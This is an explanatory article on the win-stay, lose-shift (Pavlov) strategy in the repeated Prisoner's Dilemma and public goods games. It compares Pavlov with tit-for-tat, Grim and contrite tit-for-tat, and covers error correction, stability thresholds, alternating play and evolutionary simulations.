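# Pavlov (Win-Stay, Lose-Shift) in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with Two Players and in Groups

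## The repeated dilemma, mistakes, and the Pavlov rule

Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, is a rule for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each have a reason not to. A player who follows the rule keeps the same move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Its main attraction is that it recovers from mistakes. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both are normally cooperating again two rounds later. Psychologists, economists and biologists have studied the rule since the late 1950s, mostly with two players. Many real dilemmas involve more than two parties, such as households that share a well or boats that work the same fishery, and it is far from obvious that such a simple rule still works in larger groups.

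### Three games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. The payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because T is more than R and P is more than S. Yet if both defect, each gets P instead of R. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. The repeated game usually has the added condition R > (T + S)/2, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

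Much of the theory uses a simpler version, the donation game. A player who cooperates gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, with b larger than c. A player who defects does nothing. Hence T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, point out that here R + P = T + S, so a player's total over many rounds depends only on how often each player cooperates, not on when. This makes the algebra much easier, but it is a special case, so a threshold in terms of b and c may not apply to every Prisoner's Dilemma.

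The group version is the linear public goods game. Each of n players either contributes c to a common pot or keeps it. The pot is multiplied by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and all n players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. If j players contribute, a defector earns rcj/n and a contributor earns rcj/n − c. With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, each contribution becomes 3 and returns 0.6 to every player, including the contributor, so contributing brings a net loss of 0.4 whatever the others do.

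| Contributors among the other four | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Five contributors earn 2 each and five defectors earn nothing, which is the same dilemma as before. With n = 2, the game is a donation game with a net cost of c(1 − r/2) and a benefit of rc/2. In a pair, a player who answers a defection with a defection hurts only the person responsible, but in the group of five, a player who stops contributing reduces the payoff of each of the other four by 0.6, whether they contribute or not.

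### Why repetition helps, and what mistakes do

In a single round, self-interest gives neither player a reason to cooperate. A known number of rounds does not help in theory either. Both players will defect in the last round, so nothing they do in the round before can affect it, so they defect there too, and the argument runs back to the start. (People often cooperate in such games anyway, until the last few rounds.)

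The argument works only if the players can foresee the last round. Suppose instead that after every round another follows with probability δ, and that a player in the donation game has a partner who cooperates until the player defects, then always defects. Steady cooperation earns b − c per round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). Defecting earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore does at least as well as defecting if δ is at least c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough. Biologists call this kind of cooperation direct reciprocity. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* gives as examples the exchange of favours among people, turn-taking by sticklebacks that scout for predators, and food sharing by vampire bats.

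Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. According to the classical folk theorem, which Nowak (2026) recalls in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, if the game goes on long enough, equilibrium play can yield any feasible payoffs that give both players more than mutual defection would. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so much depends on the players' strategies.

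The most famous of these is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod held around 1980. No program in those tournaments ever made a move by accident. In models with implementation errors, a player who intends one move makes the other with probability ε. Both players see the move that was actually played, whereas in models of misperception they may disagree about what happened.

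Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the first defects by accident. The second copies the defection in the next round, while the first copies the second's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another accident, which may restore cooperation or lead both to defect. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives their long-run average payoff per round as (T + R + P + S)/4, the same as for two players who choose by coin toss. In the donation game this is half the payoff from full cooperation. Lowering the error rate ε does not raise the long-run average, because accidents that restore cooperation become rarer along with those that disrupt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a tournament by Donninger in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered and tit-for-tat came sixth out of twenty-one.

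### Strategies as four probabilities

A memory-one strategy cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both players did in the last round. Apart from the opening move, four probabilities define the strategy: those of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own move. These outcomes give the player the payoffs R, S, T and P, respectively. In a long game with errors, the opening move doesn't affect the average payoff.

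| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Other's last move is enough? | Number of cooperators is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Unconditional defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q | yes | no |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

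In generous tit-for-tat, q is the probability of cooperating after the other player defects. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, set q to 1 − c/b for the donation game, the highest value that does not invite exploitation. Someone who cooperates with a generous partner gives up c now and raises the partner's chance of cooperating next time from q to 1, a gain worth b(1 − q). This gain is at least c only when q is no higher than 1 − c/b.

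Grim is the unforgiving partner in the δ calculation above, and Pavlov differs from it only in the last entry. The Pavlov row shows that two common descriptions of the rule agree. A Pavlov player continues to cooperate after R and to defect after T, but switches to defection after S and to cooperation after P. The player therefore repeats a move that earned T or R and changes one that earned P or S, which is the same as cooperating only if both players made the same move in the previous round. Imhof and colleagues describe the dividing line as an aspiration level between P and R. T lies above it, so successful exploitation counts as a win and a Pavlov player will continue it.

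With an error rate of ε, a player who intends to cooperate with probability p does so with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so at ε = 0.01 Pavlov becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99). Play between two memory-one strategies is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, with states CC, CD, DC and DD. Because errors allow any outcome to follow any other, the share of rounds spent in each state settles to a fixed value. A player's average payoff is R, S, T and P weighted by those four shares. Most of the two-player theory depends on this calculation.

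Researchers use the word "reactive" in two senses. In the strict sense, which Baek and colleagues use, a reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move, so it must cooperate with the same probability after CC as after DC, and after CD as after DD. Some researchers call such rules "memory-1/2". Tit-for-tat is reactive in this sense, but Pavlov is not, because it cooperates after CC and defects after DC, even though the partner cooperated in both cases. Others use "reactive" loosely for any rule that responds to the last round, which includes Pavlov.

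LaPorte and colleagues make a different distinction that is more directly relevant to groups. They call a memory-one rule a counting strategy if its entries for CD and DC are equal, so that the player needs to know how many people cooperated but not who they were. Pavlov and Grim are counting strategies, but tit-for-tat is not. Tit-for-tat's instruction to "copy the other player" is ambiguous in a group of five, where there are four others to copy. Pavlov's rule, "cooperate if everyone did the same thing", applies to a group of any size, and the all-or-none rule for groups has this form.

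### Where the rule came from

Researchers have rediscovered the rule repeatedly. In *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues trace it to the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley, who proposed it in 1959 to explain some odd experimental results. Pairs of people in separate rooms had pressed buttons that rewarded or punished the other person. Neither knew that the other existed, yet the rewarding choices became more common over the rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift could explain this because players need to know only their own last move and whether its result was good.

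Rapoport and Chammah came upon the rule again in their 1965 study of the Prisoner's Dilemma and called it "Simpleton". The name is partly fair, because a Pavlov player facing an unconditional defector keeps cooperating every other round, however long the game lasts. The mathematicians David and Vivian Kraines introduced the name "Pavlov" in 1989 for a family of learning rules in which a player adjusts the probability of cooperating in steps, depending on the result of the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift is the extreme case, in which the step is so large that one result determines the next move. The Kraineses preferred slower learners. Kraines and Kraines (1995) reported in *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* that the "immediate learning" version often did poorly in a population made up only of Pavlov rules.

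The rule is also called "perfect tit-for-tat" because, according to Imhof and colleagues, it forms a subgame-perfect equilibrium for typical payoffs and tit-for-tat does not. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the rule famous with *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), which reported that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. They used "Pavlov" for the single deterministic rule, which is now the usual meaning.

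The name "Pavlov" is psychologically imprecise. Pavlov's dogs learned that one event signalled another, regardless of what they did, whereas win-stay, lose-shift depends on the consequences of a player's own actions. Colman and colleagues identify it as a formal version of Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which animals tend to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and to drop those followed by discomfort.

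### Equilibrium, invasion and simulated evolution

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium with itself if no player gains by abandoning it while everyone else keeps to it. A player could deviate in infinitely many ways, but not all of them have to be checked. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) cites a result that, against a rule with a given memory, some deterministic rule with the same memory is always a best reply. For a memory-one rule in the two-player game, this leaves sixteen rules to check.

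Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter standard, under which no player can gain by deviating after any history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. Tit-for-tat generally fails it. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players has defected once. If the other retaliates, the players start alternating between T and S. If the other overlooks the defection, both go back to R in every round, which is better for a patient player. Implementation errors do produce such histories, so the stricter standard matters in practice. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* links this standard to evolution. When mistakes are always possible, a deterministic strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of play. Unconditional defection and a modified tit-for-tat both meet this condition.

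A strategy invades a population when it spreads from a few newcomers to residents who nearly all use another strategy. This tends to happen if the newcomers earn more against the residents than the residents earn among themselves. A strategy can also spread by luck if it earns the same as the residents' strategy. Without errors, for example, unconditional cooperators in a tit-for-tat population earn exactly what everyone else earns, so their number can drift upwards, and once there are enough of them, defectors can invade. In a population of size N, a single newcomer's strategy has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over if it makes no difference to payoffs. Baek and colleagues count a new strategy as advantageous if its chance is higher than that.

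In the evolutionary simulation that Nowak uses, each member of the population plays the repeated game with randomly chosen partners and adds up the payoffs. Each player then adopts a random new strategy with a small probability μ, the mutation rate. Otherwise the player picks a random role model and copies that person's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the role model's payoff minus the player's own, scaled to the number of games, and β is the strength of selection. When β = 0 this probability is 1/2 whatever the payoffs, and when β is high players nearly always copy those who do better and rarely those who do worse. The cycle repeats many thousands of times, and the researcher records which strategies are common and how much cooperation there is. In the model used by Baek and colleagues, successful players instead leave offspring, and mutants are so rare that each one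 takes over or dies out before the next appears. Such settings can affect the result, so a claim that evolution favours Pavlov always refers to a certain population size, mutation rate, error rate and set of rival strategies.

### What counts as success

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry criticizes the criteria used to defend strategies for this game as "vague and heterogeneous", and claims about Pavlov are a good example. Saying that Pavlov succeeds may mean that its users recover quickly from mistakes and keep most of the gains from cooperation. It may mean that the rule is an equilibrium, perhaps a subgame-perfect one, or that it spreads when rare and resists invasion in an evolving population. It may also be an empirical claim that people play this way, or that learning algorithms arrive at the rule without being given it.

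Even the simplest strategies can have one of these properties without the others. A group of unconditional cooperators recovers from every mistake at once, but any defector can exploit it. Unconditional defection is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but players earn nothing in the donation game when they all use it. Doing well in direct contests also doesn't determine whether a strategy succeeds in evolution. An unconditional defector never scores less than its opponent, yet a population of defectors earns less than a population of cooperators. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) likewise traces the benefits of longer memory to interactions across a population rather than to head-to-head results. Grim is perhaps the most instructive case because it is so close to Pavlov. Without errors, two Grim players cooperate forever, and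 the threat behind their cooperation is as strong as possible. After one mistake, they defect until further mistakes happen to restore cooperation.

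## Two-player analysis: how Pavlov repairs a mistake and when it is stable

Pavlov and Grim prescribe different moves only after mutual defection, but a single mistake is enough to make play under the two rules diverge. The table shows two players who follow the same rule and cooperate until the first player defects by mistake in round 2. The last row gives the share of cooperative moves in a very long game with an error rate of ε = 0.01.

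| Round | Two Pavlov players | Two tit-for-tat players | Two Grim players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | CC | CC |
| 2 (accident) | DC | DC | DC |
| 3 | DD | CD | DD |
| 4 | CC | DC | DD |
| 5 | CC | CD | DD |
| Long-run cooperation | 97% | 50% | 1.5% |

### One accidental defection

In the Pavlov pair, the player who slips in round 2 earns T, which counts as a win, and so defects again in round 3. The other earns S and switches to defection. Both now earn P, and this makes both switch back to cooperation in round 4. Two Pavlov players always intend the same move, because each cooperates if their moves matched in the previous round and defects if they didn't. If one of them slips again in round 3, the repair takes one round longer.

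Since both players intend the same move, their moves match unless exactly one of them slips. The probability of a match is (1 − ε)² + ε², or about 0.98. They therefore intend to cooperate in 98% of rounds and carry out that intention 99% of the time, which gives the 97%. For rare errors, the average payoff in the donation game is about (b − c)(1 − 3ε), because each slip leads to three defections: the slip itself and one more by each player.

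The two players do not share the loss equally. With b = 3 and c = 1, two rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned each player 4. The player who defected by mistake gets 3 and then 0, a loss of 1, while the other gets −1 and then 0, a loss of 5.

After a mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, and in the long run each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of rounds (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021, *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Grim players do even worse, because they return to cooperation only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which at ε = 0.01 happens once in ten thousand rounds.

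Generous tit-for-tat also repairs mistakes. Imhof and colleagues consider it less efficient at this than Pavlov, but that depends on how generous it is. Each defection provokes another with probability 1 − q, so one accident leads on average to 1/q defections, counting the accident itself. This is more than Pavlov's three only if q is below one-third. With b = 3 and c = 1, the most generous safe value of q is two-thirds, and the pair then loses only half as much payoff from an accident as two Pavlov players do. So any advantage Pavlov has over generous tit-for-tat must come from something other than repairing mistakes.

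### When it pays to keep to the rule

Because Pavlov returns to cooperation after one round of punishment, a player could try to exploit it by defecting on purpose, sitting out the punishment and then repeating the cycle. It is easy to work out whether this increases the player's payoff, because a Pavlov partner can be in only two states.

After CC or DD, the partner will cooperate. A player who also cooperates earns R, and the partner will cooperate again. A player who defects earns T, but the moves no longer match, so the partner will defect next. The player's best move is then to defect again, which earns P and makes the moves match, so the partner will return to cooperation. Cooperating instead would earn only S, and the partner would defect again. Deviating therefore earns T and then P, while following the rule for the same two rounds earns R twice.

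With a probability δ of another round, Pavlov is stable if

R + δR ≥ T + δP, which means δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

When the game is almost sure to continue, this becomes 2R ≥ T + P. In the donation game the requirement is δ ≥ c/(b − c), which is possible only if b/c is at least 2. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) reach the same condition in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, using a diagram of the possible moves, and credit it to Harrington and Axelrod. Unconditional defection needs no separate check, since against Pavlov it repeats the deviation forever.

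The argument covers both positions the partner can be in, including those that arise only through mistakes, so it establishes a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) shows that when the condition holds, no rule can earn more against Pavlov than Pavlov itself does, even one that randomizes or remembers more rounds.

Because Pavlov forgives, it needs a higher chance of another round than Grim does to sustain cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, that chance must be at least one in two for Pavlov and one in three for Grim, which threatens permanent defection. If b is only 1.5 times c, Grim can support cooperation in a game without errors, but Pavlov cannot. Errors also raise Pavlov's threshold a little, because they reduce a Pavlov pair's payoffs more than a defector's. At ε = 0.01, the required b/c in a very long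 game is about 2.04.

Kim and colleagues worked out the best reply to each of the sixteen deterministic memory-one rules, assuming rare errors and a very long game. Only three rules are best replies to themselves: unconditional defection always, Grim when b/c is below 3, and Pavlov when b/c is above 2. Of the three, only Pavlov keeps its users cooperating. The best reply to tit-for-tat is unconditional cooperation, and the best reply to that is unconditional defection.

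The most familiar payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, fall exactly on the stability boundary, since 2R and T + P are both 6. The minimum δ is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so any chance that the game will end makes the deviation profitable. (These payoffs do not form a donation game, because R + P is 4 and T + S is 5, so the b/c threshold does not apply.) Even in an endless game, errors give defectors the advantage. By the formulas of Imhof and colleagues, an unconditional defector averages about 3 − 1.5ε against Pavlov players, who average only about 3 − 5ε among themselves.

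A modest change in T from its standard value can make Pavlov clearly stable or clearly unstable. Boerlijst and colleagues ran their simulations with T = 3.5, where Pavlov needs a δ of only 0.25, and with T = 5.5, where no δ is high enough. If a study finds Pavlov fragile under the standard payoffs, its result may not carry over to a game with a slightly lower T, because theory already predicts trouble at the standard payoffs.

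### Why it helps to exploit unconditional cooperators

Pavlov players take advantage of anyone who never retaliates. Suppose a Pavlov player and an unconditional cooperator are both cooperating. If the Pavlov player defects by accident, it earns T and keeps defecting. If the cooperator defects by accident, the Pavlov player earns S and switches to defection, which then earns T. In both cases the exploitation lasts until the next accident by either player, which restores mutual cooperation. Over a long game, the pair therefore spends about half its time in mutual cooperation and half in exploitation. The Pavlov player averages (R + T)/2 and the cooperator (R + S)/2.

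This behaviour is unattractive, but it protects the population. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) list it as one of Pavlov's two advantages over tit-for-tat, along with correcting mistakes. Unconditional cooperators must become common before they open the way to defectors. They cannot become common in a Pavlov population, because each of them averages (R + S)/2 while the Pavlov players around them average nearly R. Hilbe and colleagues observe that such a cooperator could do better only by becoming less forgiving.

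Generous tit-for-tat lacks this protection. With q = 1 − c/b in the donation game, it is what Boerlijst and colleagues call an equalizer, a rule against which every opponent earns the same average payoff. Unconditional cooperators can therefore drift into the population.

Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated the payoffs for games that last ten rounds on average, with a 1% error rate. They used single-round payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are the donation game's payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1 with one point added to each. Each row shows what a player earns per round against the opponent at the top of the column.

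| Player | Against Pavlov | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | 2.951 | 3.097 | 0.501 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2.636 | 2.982 | 0.035 |
| Unconditional defector | 2.570 | 3.964 | 1.018 |

Pavlov earns more than unconditional cooperation in every column, so cooperators do worse than Pavlov players in any mix of these three types. In a Pavlov population, they earn about 0.3 less per round. In an endless game with the same error rate, they would earn about 1.4 less, because Pavlov players would have time to start exploiting them.

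The protection therefore depends on mistakes. If nobody ever makes one, a Pavlov player and an unconditional cooperator who both start by cooperating will cooperate forever and earn identical payoffs, so drift is possible. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, make the general point that no cooperative rule for the repeated game is evolutionarily stable without errors, but occasional errors can make Pavlov evolutionarily stable. The protection is weak when errors are very rare and games are short.

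### The cost of meeting a defector

A Pavlov player cooperates with an unconditional defector every other round, so it averages (S + P)/2 per round, or −c/2 in the donation game, while the defector averages (T + P)/2, or b/2. The defector exploits a tit-for-tat player only in the first round.

This makes it hard for Pavlov to become established, though it does not undermine a population in which nearly everyone already uses Pavlov, as long as the stability condition holds. In a long donation game with few errors, in a population of only Pavlov players and unconditional defectors, Pavlov players earn more than defectors only when they make up more than c/(b − c) of the population. With c = 1, this means more than half when b = 3 and more than a quarter when b = 5. Boerlijst and colleagues note that Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat both do badly among defectors and need some other strategy to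 reduce the number of defectors first.

One reply is to soften the rule to (1, 0, 0, x), so that a player cooperates with probability x after mutual defection instead of always. Against an unconditional defector, the softened rule cooperates in a share x/(1 + x) of rounds. But two players who both use it find it harder to return to cooperation after an accident, since both must choose to cooperate in the same round. If only one does, both defect in the next round. On average, one accident leads to (2 + 2x − x²)/x² defections in all, if no further accident occurs.

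| x | Share of rounds in which it cooperates with a defector | Average number of defections after one accident | Minimum b/c without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Pavlov) | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 219 | 1.1 |

The last column applies Park and colleagues' conditions for a long game without errors, which reduce to b/c ≥ 1 + x for this family of rules. Softening therefore makes cooperation possible at lower values of b/c, as well as limiting losses to defectors. But the drawbacks still outweigh these advantages unless the change is small. Moving from x = 1 to x = 0.5 cuts losses to a defector by a third but almost quadruples the loss from each accident between cooperating players.

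A softened rule is also not a best reply to itself once errors occur. When two players who use it have both just defected, each would do better to cooperate for certain if b/c is above 1 + x, because this restores steady cooperation sooner. The best reply to softened Pavlov is therefore plain Pavlov. Kim and colleagues observe more generally that almost every probabilistic memory-one rule has a single best reply, which is deterministic. Softening may help while defectors are common, but in a population without them, players have an incentive to move x back towards 1.

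Punishing for longer is another option, with its own price in slower repair, and the all-or-none rule does this when k is above 1.

### Taking turns

The analysis so far assumes that the two players move at the same time, but players often take turns, as when one person does a favour this week and the other returns it next month. In this alternating game, each player still looks at both players' latest moves, but the two no longer look at the same pair of moves.

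This is a serious problem for Pavlov. Suppose players A and B are taking turns and cooperating when A defects by mistake. B sees that A's defection doesn't match B's own cooperation, so B defects. A now sees two defections and cooperates. That cooperation doesn't match B's last move, so B defects again, which leads A to defect. Starting with the mistake, the moves run D, D, C, D, D, C and so on, with each player cooperating a third of the time. In simultaneous play, the players would have returned to cooperation together, but here one switches back while the other is still responding to an earlier mismatch.

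Only another accident can end the cycle, and only one accident in three restores cooperation. The other two shift the pair to a different point in the cycle. Since any accident disrupts cooperation, the pair spends a quarter of its time in steady cooperation and three-quarters in the cycle. Its overall rate of cooperation is 50%, no better than tit-for-tat's.

Sigmund and Nowak (1994), in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, found that evolution in the alternating game tended towards generous tit-for-tat and that win-stay, lose-shift could succeed only with a longer memory. Frean reached a similar conclusion in the same year and proposed a rule called firm-but-fair, which Hauert and Stenull write as (1, 0, 1, 2/3). Unlike a Pavlov player, someone using this rule goes back to cooperating after exploiting the other player, and cooperates only two-thirds of the time after mutual defection.

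Park and colleagues later explained why these features matter. Without errors, the order of moves does not affect which memory-one rules can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, and Pavlov is still among them when b/c is at least 2. With errors, no deterministic memory-one rule can do so when players alternate moves. A player must always cooperate after the other has cooperated, which excludes Pavlov, and must cooperate with a particular intermediate probability after mutual defection. The rules that meet these conditions form a line with generous tit-for-tat at one end and a version of firm-but-fair at the other. With b = 3, c = 1 and very rare errors, that version of firm-but-fair cooperates after mutual defection with probability 2/3, the value Hauert and Stenull list.

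When players alternate moves, the population also loses its protection against unconditional cooperators. All the rules on this line reward every act of cooperation, so in a population using one of them, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same payoff as everyone else and can spread by random drift. Cooperation can still evolve in the alternating game, but no memory-one rule protects it as well as Pavlov can when players move simultaneously.

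The restriction matters because, as Park and colleagues argue, most reciprocal help in nature is not simultaneous. Rules with longer memory may overcome it. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, searched for such rules for the alternating game with errors, and Imhof and colleagues cite this work as evidence that rules based on win-stay, lose-shift can correct mistakes there too. However, the added memory takes away some of the simplicity that made the original rule attractive.

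### Contrite tit-for-tat

Another way to correct errors is to track who was at fault. The economist Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat, which does this, in 1986, and Boerlijst and colleagues compare it with Pavlov in detail. Each player is in good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts a player in bad standing unless the player was provoked, meaning that they were in good standing and the other player was not. A contrite player cooperates except when provoked.

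Suppose the first of two contrite players defects by accident and falls into bad standing. In the next round that player cooperates, while the other defects with good reason and stays in good standing. Both are now in good standing and cooperate from then on. The sequence is CC, DC, CD, CC, which restores cooperation in the same round as Pavlov does but with two defections instead of three. The losses are also shared more fairly. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player loses 2, whereas under Pavlov the player who made the mistake loses 1 and the other loses 5.

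Boerlijst and colleagues find that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable whatever the exact payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that players sometimes make mistakes and the game is likely to continue. It is therefore stable with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, unlike Pavlov. It is as good as tit-for-tat at invading a population of defectors, and it remains stable when players take turns.

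Its weak point is misperception. Suppose one contrite player wrongly believes that the other has just defected. The first player retaliates and considers this justified. The other player sees an unprovoked attack, so it retaliates and also feels justified. Neither sees any reason for contrition, and they take turns defecting as two tit-for-tat players would.

Two Pavlov players recover from the same misunderstanding. The one who misread the move thinks the moves differed and defects, while the other cooperates. Both can see that these latest moves differ, so they both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, as usual. The repair doesn't depend on who was at fault or whether the players agree about it.

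| Rule | Recovers from an accidental move | Recovers from a misread move | Recovers when players take turns and one slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | no | no | no |
| Generous tit-for-tat | yes, after a random delay | yes, after a random delay | yes, after a random delay |
| Pavlov | yes | yes | no |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | yes | no | yes |

When Pavlov plays against contrite tit-for-tat, both players cooperate in only a third of rounds in the long run, according to Boerlijst and colleagues. In the donation game, their average payoff is five-ninths of what full cooperation would bring. Each rule does better against itself than the other does against it, so whichever is already established tends to keep the other out.

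Contrite tit-for-tat also needs more information than Pavlov. Hauert and Stenull point out that a player has to know the other's standing as well as the other's moves. No finite record of past moves is always enough to determine standing. If two players have been taking turns defecting for longer than the record covers, only the one who defected first is in bad standing, and the record no longer includes that first defection.

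## Evolutionary simulations with two players

Once nearly everyone uses Pavlov, defectors cannot spread if b/c is well above 2. But Pavlov does badly while defectors are common, so this does not explain how a population would come to use it. To study that, evolutionary simulations start from defection or random play and let new strategies appear, spread and die out.

### The 1993 simulations

Pavlov owes its reputation to the simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1993. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) describes how they worked. All four probabilities of a memory-one strategy could evolve, but only between 0.001 and 0.999, so mistakes were always possible. Each of the 40 runs began with players who cooperated half the time, whatever had happened before. About once every 100 generations, a few players with a random new strategy joined the population, for a total of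 about 100,000 new strategies in ten million generations. A strategy's share of the population rose or fell according to its payoff in the previous generation, and strategies that fell below 0.1% dropped out.

More than 80% of the runs ended with a strategy close to Pavlov, and the others with generous tit-for-tat. In one run that Brembs follows in detail, a strategy close to unconditional defection took over after large early swings. Around generation 92,000 a near-copy of tit-for-tat spread, but generous tit-for-tat soon replaced it. More forgiving strategies then drifted in and let defectors return, and a version of Grim became dominant. Tit-for-tat invaded again, but this time a strategy with the probabilities (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946) replaced it and lasted until generation ten million.

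The value of 0.946 is revealing. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Brembs uses, pure Pavlov sits exactly on its stability boundary and errors tip the balance towards defectors. Cooperating a little less often after mutual defection solves this. Against the softened rule (1, 0, 0, x), an unconditional defector earns T once and then P for an average of 1/x rounds, or (xT + P)/(1 + x) per round. This is less than R if

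x < (R − P)/(T − R).

For the standard payoffs the limit is 1, so when errors are rare, almost any reduction of x below 1 is enough to keep defectors out. At x = 0.946 a defector averages 2.94, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. A higher x also restores cooperation faster after a mistake, so it makes sense that x evolved to just below 1.

The formula also predicts how the outcome changes with the payoffs. Pure Pavlov is safe if T is 3.5, but if T is 5.5, x has to be below 0.8, and each accident then leads to at least 4.6 defections instead of three. The 80% figure therefore cannot be carried over to other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

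In another model from 1993, which Brembs also describes, Nowak and Sigmund allowed only the sixteen deterministic memory-one rules, with rare errors and new invaders arriving at a steady low rate. Rules could not be softened with intermediate probabilities, and at some rates of invasion the population never settled. Tit-for-tat gave way to Pavlov and to a more generous rule. Then (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection, invaded both. Unconditional defectors and Grim players displaced it in turn, until tit-for-tat spread again. Against Pavlov, (0, 0, 0, 1) earns T, P and R in rotation. With the standard payoffs this averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so pure Pavlov is again at the borderline of resisting invasion.

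### Why tit-for-tat often has to come first

Tit-for-tat needs far fewer players than Pavlov to spread among defectors. In a very long game with b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of ε = 0.01, the formulas of Imhof and colleagues give unconditional defectors an average of 0.02 per round among themselves, due to accidental cooperation. A tit-for-tat player among them averages 0.01, only slightly less. Two tit-for-tat players average 1 with each other, so tit-for-tat players do better than defectors once they make up about 1% of the population, while Pavlov players need to make up about half.

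Once tit-for-tat has displaced the defectors, Pavlov can easily replace it. When a Pavlov player meets a tit-for-tat player, each averages 1, the same as two tit-for-tat players, so Pavlov players are at no disadvantage while they are rare. When two Pavlov players meet, each averages almost 2. Tit-for-tat players do worse with each other because they keep falling into long runs of retaliation.

In simulations with reactive strategies from 1992, defectors first multiplied by exploiting overly forgiving players. As these players disappeared, defectors mostly met each other, while the few players close to tit-for-tat (TFT) still did well together. Generous tit-for-tat then took over. Brembs quotes Nowak and Sigmund on these simulations: "TFT's strictness is salutary for the community, but harms its own." Pavlov could not have taken over because reactive strategies ignore their own last move,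 which Pavlov uses.

### Four strategies and two thresholds

Imhof and colleagues modeled this mathematically. One player reproduces at a time, with a probability that depends on a baseline fitness plus the player's payoff, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. Mutations are so rare that nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time. The researchers call a strategy "selected" if the share of time that nearly everyone uses it approaches 100% as population size increases.

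| Strategies in the donation game | Selected strategy |
|---|---|
| Unconditional defector, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| The same two and unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
| Unconditional defector and Pavlov, with or without unconditional cooperator | Pavlov if b/c is above 3 and selection is weak; unconditional defector if b/c is below 3 |
| All four | Pavlov if b/c is above 2; unconditional defector if b/c is below 2 |

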